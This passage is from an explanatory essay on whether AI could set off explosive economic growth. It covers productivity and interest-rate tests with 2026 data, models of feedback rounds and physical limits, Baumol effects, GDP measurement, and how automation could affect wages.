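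A more serious weakness is that some of the tests could give the same results at the start of a singularity as in ordinary times. In Nordhaus's model, if capital starts with a third of income and its quantity grows by 2% a year on top of the 10% gain in efficiency, its share rises by only about half a percentage point a year at first, which is about the pace he observed. But output in the model would already be growing by 4% a year with no extra workers. A rising capital share is therefore evidence of a singularity only when productivity growth rises with it.

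The tests would also miss a feedback loop that was still confined to AI research.

### The same tests in late 2026

American productivity growth has been respectable but has not accelerated during the past year. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures showing that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly rates fluctuate, and official revisions can be large. The second-quarter figure was revised from 1.4% to 2.1%.

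Comparisons with a year earlier are more reliable. By that measure, productivity grew 2.1% in the third quarter, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The August edition of FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows growth of between 2.1% and 2.9% in the previous five quarters.

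The longer comparison is more favourable to the optimists. The Tribune gives average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the later period began three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain all of the improvement. The higher rate is also close to the long-run average. A reasonable threshold for a departure from that average would be growth above 4% a year for at least three years, without a recession just beforehand. That rate would be nearly double the recent average, and three years would be too long for an ordinary rebound.

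Capital's share has risen as Nordhaus projected. BLS (2026) put labour's share of output at 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counts the rest as capital income, so capital's share was 47%. In his chart of business income, which ends in 2015, capital's share never exceeded 42%. It has since risen by about half a point a year, though the data may be revised. At that rate, it would not reach 80% until the 2090s.

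This does not show that AI is replacing workers. Labour's share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online attributes the decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation, which can raise capital's share without raising growth. The series is also volatile. The first estimates for 2026 showed labour's share dropping from 53.7% to 52.9% in a single quarter. It would be evidence of a departure if capital's share rose by more than a percentage point a year for several years while productivity growth also climbed.

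Real hourly compensation rose by 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, about half as fast as productivity. In Nordhaus's simulation, by contrast, wages grow faster and faster as long as people still have work that machines cannot fully replace.

Investment is harder to interpret, because a boom in data centres raises information capital's share of the capital stock whether or not the computers replace anyone. The price of the equipment helps to show whether substitution is taking place. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25 and prices falling by 10% a year relative to other capital, spending on information equipment should grow about 2.5% a year faster than other investment. A rise in spending caused by scarce, expensive chips is little evidence of substitution. A departure from past trends would require information capital's share to grow for many years while its price kept falling,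 and total capital to grow faster than output. Between 2000 and 2015, the price of computers and their share of the capital stock both fell.

Outside information technology, there is still no sign of a general acceleration. Manufacturing is a useful test because cars and steel are easier to measure than legal advice. Productivity there grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, rising 2.2% in durable goods and falling 1.7% in other goods. One quarter is weak evidence either way. Growth above 4% a year across many industries that do not make computers would be strong evidence, because it would show that machines were improving work where they had long made little difference.

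### What interest rates could reveal

Productivity figures describe the past, while long-term interest rates depend on what people expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, to test whether financial markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and borrowers must then offer more to attract their money. A standard formula for this is

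real interest rate = ρ + γ × expected growth of consumption per person

where ρ measures impatience and γ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

Markets would react much less to a mere possibility of explosive growth. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will average 30% over the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. With the same ρ and γ, the ten-year real rate would be only about one percentage point higher than if they ruled out fast growth. With a 50% chance, it would be about six points higher. Government borrowing could easily raise rates by one point, so a convincing signal would be a rise of five points or more in long-term real rates in several countries at once.

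Even then, interest rates would be an ambiguous signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that people who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save, as do people who expect it to make them richer, so high rates could reflect either expectation. Low rates are ambiguous too, since investors may be wrong or may expect the gains to go to other people.

The return on capital also helps to separate the two camps. Nordhaus recalls that Keynes expected capital to become so plentiful that its return would fall almost to zero. This happens when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below one. If σ is above one and capital keeps improving, the return rises instead.

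Short-term interest rates in 2026 show no sign that a growth explosion has begun. The Federal Reserve's overnight rate was between 3.50% and 3.75% in August (ColoradoBiz, 2026). Official pay and productivity figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5% over the year to the third quarter, so the real overnight rate was close to zero. If machines could quickly pay for themselves, demand for loans at that rate would be far higher. The central bank sets the rate to manage inflation and employment, so it is a poor guide to the growth investors expect in the 2030s.

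### Forecasts that data can test

Some people in the AI industry expect growth to rise sharply within a few years. FAI quotes Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. An OpenAI employee known as Roon guesses that American growth will exceed 5% in 2027.

To see what growth rates would be evidence of a break from the old trend, FAI fitted a standard statistical model to American growth from late 2020 to 2025 and projected it through 2027. Even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the range that should contain 99% of outcomes, but a quarter at 5% would fall within it. Growth could therefore match Roon's forecast for 2027 without showing a break from the trend, while growth as fast as Musk forecast would be evidence of one.

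The range applies to each quarter separately, so over the nine quarters that FAI projects, there is about a 9% chance that at least one would fall outside it by luck, if the quarters are independent. Recoveries from recessions can also produce very fast quarters. Two consecutive quarters above 10%, with no slump before them, would be much harder to attribute to luck or a recovery.

Forecasts alone are weak evidence, given their poor record. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the economy could soon grow safely by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024, American growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. FAI's author expects AI to bring only modest gains in measured income through 2035.

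A change of mind among economists would be more informative than another forecast from the AI industry. If the median economist in a survey like the one by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues came to expect growth above 5% a year for a decade, it would mean that many economists no longer expected weak links to limit growth.

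## What would end the acceleration, and what would follow it

If growth broke from its old trend, it would eventually run into limits that hardly matter today. Some would cap the growth rate of output, and others its level.

One limit on the acceleration is the time that feedback takes. In the growth equation, dY/dt = kY^r, any increase in output immediately starts to produce further increases. Ord pointed out in August 2026 that real feedback comes in rounds. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each round of audio feedback takes about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to travel between them. A round in which an AI system helps design and train its successor may take months.

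### Why fixed rounds never reach infinity

Roodman gives the example of an economy that reinvests its output once a generation. Each generation adds the square of the current level, so inputs grow from 1 unit to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is super-exponential, but the total is finite after any number of generations because it is the sum of a finite number of finite additions. If the same economy reinvested continuously, it would follow a hyperbola and reach infinity at the end of the first generation.

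Real improvements overlap instead of arriving in separate steps. Ord also considers a version in which growth today depends on the level of technology a fixed time ago, and this fixed delay still rules out infinite output, just as a fixed round does.

A finite-time singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before a definite date, so the rounds must shorten towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, although the first million rounds take only about 14 years. If the first round lasts a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years.

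Ord proved that a singularity occurs if and only if the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and the improvements add up to infinity. The second condition is easy to meet, since adding one unit per round is enough. But if the rounds shorten too slowly, no singularity occurs, however large the improvements are.

Ever shorter doubling times are not evidence of an approaching singularity. In one of Ord's examples, an AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

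### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop whose rounds shorten fast enough to produce a singularity. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computers become infinitely fast after four years.

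The original model, in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also includes money:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, and the constant A is set so that x doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. If a year's spending initially adds a tenth of the existing community's capacity, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to under five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to over 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the community could still grow at least 100-fold in the 11 years of the first case.

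Now suppose that no round in the simplified version can be shorter than a month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later round. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and their speed then doubles every month.

| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Later growth |
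|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 260,000 times | about 4,100-fold a year |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | fourfold a year |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | twofold a year |

The table assumes that every round still doubles computing speed. If faster machines could achieve more in each round, growth would keep accelerating even after the rounds stopped getting shorter.

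The theorem does not show that a minimum exists, but Ord thinks one is very likely because of how long different improvements take. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the main stage of AI training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those rewrites alone would probably soon stop producing gains. This is a reasonable argument against infinite growth but a weak one against dangerously fast growth, since, as Ord notes, even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI research into each year.

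Some measures could also reach infinity without anything infinite happening. If a machine stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, although its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord says that METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this, so an infinite horizon would not imply unlimited intelligence.

### Kurzweil's intermediate case

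Kurzweil preferred a curve between exponential and hyperbolic growth. In doubly exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so it doubles at fixed intervals. The equation is

dA/dt = kA log A

In the earlier example with r at 2, output becomes infinite after 33 years. If the growth rate instead started at the same 3% and doubled every 17 years, it would be about 12% after 33 years, and output would be less than nine times its starting level.

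Kurzweil favored double exponential growth mainly because it never reaches infinity, but he also thought the data supported it. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) begins with a model in which knowledge makes computers faster and faster computers produce more knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He then reports that the growth rate in his data had been rising exponentially. This pattern may describe computing, but growth in world output has slowed since the 1960s.

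The logarithm could come from researchers learning a little from one another. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, their combined output follows Kurzweil's equation.

With continuous feedback, only a narrow range of equations gives this result. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec found that multiplying x by (1 + log x) produces doubly exponential growth, but squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again. In his first model, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), each new piece of knowledge multiplied computer speed. He called this "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. But he still got a singularity when he assumed only that total computing power grows with the square of knowledge.

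If the time each round of feedback takes cannot shrink towards zero, any growth that keeps accelerating is super-exponential without a singularity. Ord considers this the default.

### Energy, land and materials

Energy limits the level of output unless the economy can keep producing more from each unit of energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" at which heat from sources such as fossil fuels and nuclear fusion, added to sunlight, would raise the Earth's surface to 100 °C. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) sets the limit at irreversible ecological collapse instead. It predicts that AI will save energy at first, in shipping for example, and then use far more as production expands.

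A rough calculation puts such ceilings far above current energy use. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of energy, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Waste heat equal to 1% of that sunlight would directly warm the surface by about 0.7 °C. Solar panels add little new heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. Panels covering a tenth of the world's land and turning a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply roughly 500 terawatts.

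The table shows how soon the economy would reach each level if energy use grew as fast as output.

| Energy use | Multiple of today's | At 3% growth | At 30% growth | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 25 | 109 years | 12 years | 5 years |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 | 139 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| Surface at 100 °C, ignoring the greenhouse effect | about 20,000 | 335 years | 38 years | 14 years |

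In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from those limits. The table supports their view for the start of such growth. But at 30% a year, the economy could reach an environmental ceiling within two decades unless it used energy much more efficiently or moved production into space.

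Land caps output only if nothing can replace it. Otherwise it limits the growth rate, as natural resources do in Trammell and Korinek's model. Taller buildings and indoor farms could save land, but they need more energy and materials.

Mining makes up only about 1% of American output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little, according to Binder (2026) in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He thinks there are enough minerals for a far larger economy, but that cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold. He estimates that giving up fossil fuels altogether would also slow growth, so that a fully automated economy would double in closer to two years than one.

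### Construction and experiments

Construction limits the growth rate, because an economy cannot use a factory or power station until it is built. Binder estimated this limit from official tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings each one held. He assumed that machines do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

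Physical output would take about a year to double, or well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months. These estimates assume no new technology, and Binder thinks that production methods designed for machines would allow faster growth. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood".

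Growth would start more slowly, because the automated factories do not exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gearboxes also limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times current output, though Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

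Experiments limit the growth rate too. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many AI researchers design it. If each round of experiments has to wait for the previous one and can improve technology by only a limited percentage, growth has a maximum rate. Faster computers would help improve simulations, which might then replace some experiments. Sandberg (2018) found that computing is still far from its physical speed limits, while communication and sensing have already reached theirs.

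### Growth after the transition

A cap on the growth rate would leave the economy growing exponentially at a new, faster pace, while a cap on the level of output would make output follow an S-curve. An economy could reach both limits in turn. Ord outlines such a path for AI, in which progress speeds up as machines take over research, settles at a fast exponential rate once rounds of research cannot get shorter, and then levels off near a ceiling.

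Levelling off need not end growth in the wider economy. If energy use had reached its ceiling but each unit of energy produced 1% more every year, output would still grow by 1% a year. People would be far richer than today, but growth would be slower than it is now.

Growth could also slow long before it reaches any physical limit. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, a few tasks that always need people are enough to slow it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI progress sustains its own acceleration for a time and then slows as computing power, data or human judgement runs short. Kremer's feedback between population and ideas weakened in a similar way when richer families had fewer children.

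The acceleration might also end because people decide they have enough. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in under four years. He expects growth to continue past that point, because countries and companies that stopped reinvesting would fall behind their competitors.

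Hyperbolic growth that reaches a maximum rate can look much like one of Hanson's eras. Suppose output has long grown at a steady 3% a year when feedback with r at 2 begins, and that output can never double in less than a year. Growth reaches this limit after about 32 years, when output is 23 times its starting level. Over the next ten years, output rises another thousandfold. On a graph where each doubling has the same height, output follows a straight line, which then curves upward into a much steeper straight line.

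This transition is slower than those in Hanson's history, where each new era took over in much less time than the old economy needed to double. Here the transition takes 32 years, longer than the old doubling time of 23 years. For it to fit within one old doubling time, r would have to be about 2.4 or more. Growth also speeds up only 23-fold, compared with 60- to 250-fold in the earlier transitions.

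Figures for individual industries could help distinguish between the two explanations while the change was under way. In Hanson's account, a new sector already grows at the new era's pace while it is still tiny. Robot and chip factories that doubled every year while they were a small part of the economy would fit his view. If no industry grew that fast at first, and growth rates rose across the economy as output increased, hyperbolic growth would be the better explanation.

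## When change would be uneven between tasks and industries

An industry can double its output every two or three years without making the whole economy grow quickly. Total growth is an average of the growth rates of all industries, weighted by how much people spend on each:

total growth = share₁ × growth₁ + share₂ × growth₂ + …

A fast-growing industry drives total growth only if it keeps a large share of spending as its products become abundant. Whether it does depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between its products and everything else.

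### One fast industry and one slow one

Suppose two industries each start with half of all spending. One grows by 30% a year and the other by 1%. In the first year, total growth is half of 30% plus half of 1%, or 15.5%, whatever the value of σ.

After ten years, the fast industry produces 13.8 times as much as at the start and the slow one 1.1 times as much. The fast industry's output has therefore grown 12.5-fold relative to the slow one's. In the model that Jones and Tonetti use, the shares of spending then follow from

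share₁ / share₂ = (relative output)^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio of shares is 1/12.5, or 0.08. The fast industry's share of spending is then 0.08/1.08, or about 7%, and total growth is 0.07 × 30% plus 0.93 × 1%, or about 3%. If σ is 2, the exponent is 1/2 and the ratio is √12.5, or about 3.5. The fast industry's share is then 3.5/4.5, or about 78%, and total growth is about 24%.

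| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast industry's share after 10 years | 7% | 50% | 78% |
| Total growth after 10 years | 3% | 15.5% | 24% |
| Total output, relative to the start | 2.0 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| Total growth after 20 years | 1.2% | 15.5% | 28% |

Prices explain the difference. When σ is 0.5, buyers have little use for more of the fast industry's product. Its relative price falls by a factor of 156, far more than its relative output rises, so its share of revenue shrinks. When σ is 2, the relative price falls by a factor of only 3.5, and the industry comes to make up most of the economy.

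When σ is below one, uneven progress therefore slows the growth of total output. If both industries had grown by 15.5% a year, total output would have risen 4.2-fold in ten years instead of doubling.

Speeding up more of the economy mostly postpones the slowdown. The next table keeps σ at 0.5 and varies the share of the economy that grows by 30% a year. The rest grows by 1% a year.

| Fast tasks' share of spending at the start | First year | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
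|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5% | 3% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 27% | 13% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 30% | 27% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If every task is essential, lasting fast growth requires machines to take over nearly all tasks, and eventually the rest. The table somewhat understates growth in the early years, because workers who leave the fast tasks could move to the slow ones and raise output there.

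### Baumol's cost disease and cheap computers

When σ is below one, slow-improving services take a growing share of spending and hold back total growth, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did 200 years ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts become relatively expensive. The word "disease" is a little misleading, because people in such an economy can afford more of everything, including concerts.

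Computing is an example of the same process in a fast-improving industry. Although chips have become vastly more powerful, the share of American private business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti, because "rapid price declines dominate", as Jones puts it. An industry with a 3% share that grows by 30% a year adds only 0.9 percentage points to total growth.

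This fits a σ below one but is not conclusive. The rise in the late 1990s fits a σ above one better, and Nordhaus found a slight increase after 2000 in a different measure, computers' share of spending. The comparison with AI is also limited, because computers became cheap at a fairly narrow set of tasks, while AI could keep taking over new ones. Each new task would add to AI's share of income even as falling prices reduced its income from the old ones.

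### Thinking first, physical work later

Tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Jones and Tonetti give the usual explanation that evolution improved human walking, vision and dexterity over millions of years but never selected people for chess or advanced mathematics. If the pattern holds, AI will take over much thinking work while people still do most physical work.

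In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what would happen to the last tasks that machines become able to do. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, including physical work through the machinery they control, and that each task requires a different amount of computing power. Some tasks, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, are bottlenecks, meaning output cannot keep growing unless they expand or become ever more valuable. Others, such as crafts or hospitality, are supplementary and can stay the same size while the economy grows.

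In this model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If they did only part of it, that part would keep expanding while the human part stayed fixed. The human part would become so valuable that automating it would be worthwhile, however much computing power that took. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Uneven progress among essential tasks is therefore temporary, though it could last a long time.

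In a short preprint, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) illustrates how long the gap between automating thinking work and physical work could last. The example assumes that each kind of work accounts for half of output and that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is one. An hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to replace as an hour of thinking, and computing power grows by 22% a year. In this example, machines take over thinking work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, labour earns half of all income, and output grows at about half the rate of computing power.

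The gap of 81 years depends only on the ten-million-fold difference in cost and on how fast computing power grows. Both are very uncertain. The estimates that Bara cites allow a difference from a hundredfold to ten-million-fold. If computing power doubled every ten months, as the capacity of AI chips recently has, the gap would be about 19 years for a ten-million-fold difference and five and a half years for a hundredfold difference.

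The example is useful for showing the order of events and what determines the gap between them, but its dates mean little. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² operations a second but uses 10²² operations a year in the example, about 30 million times too few. Correcting this alone would make both dates 86 years earlier, and machines would have taken over thinking work in about 1950.

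Restrepo's model also assumes that computing power will keep growing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question this in their reply, *Discussion*. The performance that a dollar buys in conventional processors grew by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Even where automation is already possible, it may not pay. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks, such as inspection, which found that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

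### Smooth growth until the last tasks

The order in which tasks are automated also determines whether growth rises smoothly or jumps. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that an economy with many parts should improve smoothly, because repeated improvements to one part bring smaller and smaller gains to the whole. The computing power available at a given price had long doubled every couple of years, but word processor users noticed little difference between one generation of computers and the next. Most innovation also consists of small improvements by the people who build and use things.

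This argument works well as long as each task is a small part of what limits output, but less well when automation is nearly complete. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with σ at 0.5, and each year machines make one more task infinitely productive. By the weak-link formula, output after k tasks are automated is 100/(100−k) times its starting level.

| Task automated | Rise in output that year |
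|---|---|
| 1st | 1% |
| 50th | 2% |
| 90th | 10% |
| 99th | 100% |

Each step automates one task, but late in the process that task is a large part of what still limits output. The formula gives an infinite rise for the last task, so something outside the model, such as energy or construction, would become the limit. A lower σ makes the path smoother. With σ at 0.3, automating the 99th task raises output by 35% instead of doubling it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, too, growth explodes only once the last weak links are automated.

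Hanson allowed for a jump in growth if machines became able to do a vast number of tasks at about the same time. Moravec's paradox makes a single such jump less likely, because mental and physical work would probably be automated at different times.

How abruptly machines take over the last tasks depends on what had kept them from doing those tasks. If the obstacle is a shortage of computing power, the change is gradual. By Restrepo's formula, growth in Bara's example would rise from about 10% a year when machines start doing physical work to 18% in year 100, and would then continue toward 22%.

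If the obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate a task, the change can be sudden. Suppose machines supply 1,000 units of thinking and people supply one unit of physical work. With σ at 0.5 and both kinds of work equally important, output is just under 2. If engineers then learn to automate physical work using the same computing power per unit as thinking, and half of the computing power moves to it, each kind of work gets about 500 units and output rises to about 500. That 250-fold rise would take only as long as building the robots. Thompson and colleagues expect some tasks to be automated when computing gets cheaper and others when AI gets better.

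### What GDP would show

Statisticians calculate growth in real GDP (output adjusted for price changes) much as in the two-industry example, weighting each product's growth by its current share of spending and updating the weights regularly. When σ is 0.5, output in that example doubles in ten years, but it would rise 7.4-fold if they valued everything at the starting prices. The lower figure is a better guide to how much people gain, because by then they place little value on more of the fast industry's product, but it is a poor guide to how much the technology has changed.

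Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, shows in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that real GDP reliably tracks well-being only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their budget in the same way at every level of income. This condition fails in practice because the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor do. Thompson and colleagues raise a similar objection to Restrepo's model, because rising incomes shift demand towards health care, education and entertainment.

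When tastes change with income, a new product can make people better off and still lower GDP growth. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before, plus music, but total growth falls below 5% and eventually approaches 1%.

Measured GDP also depends on the order of events. Suppose quartets take half of all spending for 20 years. Growth is then 3% a year, and GDP rises by 81% instead of 165%. If quartets then disappear, people have exactly as much food as if quartets had never existed, but measured GDP is permanently lower.

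Trammell takes this to an extreme in a model where the output of every product eventually becomes infinite, yet GDP growth stays constant. By the time a product becomes unlimited, it is free, and people have moved their spending to newer products that are still scarce. He compares this to books. Anyone can open endless digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books.

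Unlike Baumol's cost disease as economists usually apply it to AI, this does not require any task that only people can do. It does require a steady supply of new products whose output grows slowly while people are spending heavily on them. Trammell gives two reasons to expect such slow growth. Researchers would have to divide their efforts among more products, and producers often improve slowly while a product is new and they make little of it. But the output of new products can also grow faster than average, as it did for semiconductors, and then it raises GDP growth. Turner, in *Capitalism in the Age of Robots*, claims that faster technological advance will mean slower measured productivity growth, but Trammell's examples show only that it can.

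A more familiar problem is that statisticians miss much of the benefit when a new product first appears, especially if it is free. Surveys can help by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Trammell thinks this problem can be fixed in principle, but better surveys would not solve the problem of changing tastes.

He still thinks full automation would probably raise GDP growth enormously, because machines that build machines could multiply very quickly. But he sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, will permanently limit GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate. These estimates are personal judgements with a huge range of uncertainty.

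A radical change in technology could therefore leave GDP growth close to its old trend, and there would then be no growth singularity by that measure. Trammell suggests choosing a measure to suit the question, such as energy use to measure how fast the economy is consuming physical resources. Output figures for individual industries would also show rapid change that can't be seen in total GDP.

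## When change would be uneven between people and countries

Fast growth would not raise wages by itself. In a competitive market, people earn roughly what one more worker would add to output. Automation raises that amount by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but lowers it by pushing more workers into those tasks. The balance between these effects determines whether people can still live on their wages or have to depend on income from what they own.

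### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task people can. Machines take over tasks in order of complexity. All tasks are essential to some degree, and on any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output is

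Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines, L the number of workers and A the general level of productivity. The table shows the result for ten machines per worker, with A at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
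| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, workers gain because plentiful machines do the automated tasks while people concentrate on the rest. Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. After that, so many people crowd into the few remaining tasks that each person adds little. Once machines can do 91% of tasks, a worker adds no more value than a machine, so wages reach their lowest point before automation is complete.

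More machines delay the fall in wages, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Korinek and Suh assume that 10% of capital wears out each year and that people eventually save 56% of output, so the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year. With those values, their formulas give these long-run results.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth | Labour's share of income |
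|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | settles at 57% |
| 5% | 10% a year | settles at 29% |
| 12% | 12% a year | falls towards zero |
| More than 18% | none, after a collapse | falls towards zero |

(For the third case the paper prints that labour's share rises to one. That must be a slip, because wages there grow more slowly than output.)

The saving rate matters as much as the pace of automation. Rich countries save far less than 56% of their output. At a saving rate of 25%, the stock of machines could grow by only 2.5% a year, and wages would collapse if machines took over more than 2.5% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year since 1950.

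Korinek and Suh also simulate four paths. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, while growth settles at 18% a year. If they can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth path, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks still done by humans. Wages collapse, but start growing again around year nine, when investment has made labour scarce again. Korinek concludes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that policy has to be adaptive because the paths differ so much.

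In the model, full automation lowers the wage from 1.40, the level implied by the starting values, to 0.5, a drop of 64%. But Trammell and Korinek point out that existing data cannot determine the final wage, because the same data also fit models in which a worker is worth much more, or much less, than one unit of capital after full automation.

### What a worker earns when machines can do everything

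Hanson expected the pay of copied minds to fall to the cost of running them, and these models determine human wages in a similar way. In Restrepo's version, a worker earns the value of the computing power that would do the same work. If replacing an hour of nursing took computing power that could otherwise produce $40 of goods, a nurse would earn about $40 an hour, and would still earn that if the economy became a thousand times larger.

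This result requires that computing power grows without limit, that machines can do every kind of work, and that the computing power needed for each task eventually stops falling. People may still do supplementary jobs, such as crafts, but these jobs pay less than the cost of the computing power that could replace the workers. If they paid more, employers would automate them.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could set up a zone without AI and work there for the same wages as before. His result differs from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two models have different starting conditions. Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power, so workers lose nothing by returning to the old methods. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker. Full automation roughly triples what a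 unit of capital earns, so workers who went back to the old methods would have to pay about three times as much for their equipment. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them.

In both models, labour's share of income falls towards zero under full automation. In Restrepo's model, that share can be no larger than human brainpower's share of all computing power. Once machines had as much computing power as all workers together, labour would earn at most half of income. If machines' computing power then grew by 22% a year, labour's share would drop to 1% within about 23 years. If it doubled every ten months, the drop would take five and a half years.

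If a shortage of computing power delays automation, total wages rise steadily and people have time to move to other tasks. If the delay comes from a method nobody has found yet, a breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay. Until then, people whose work nobody can automate may earn a large premium. Restrepo shows that this premium always disappears once machines can do the last task that suits those people's skills.

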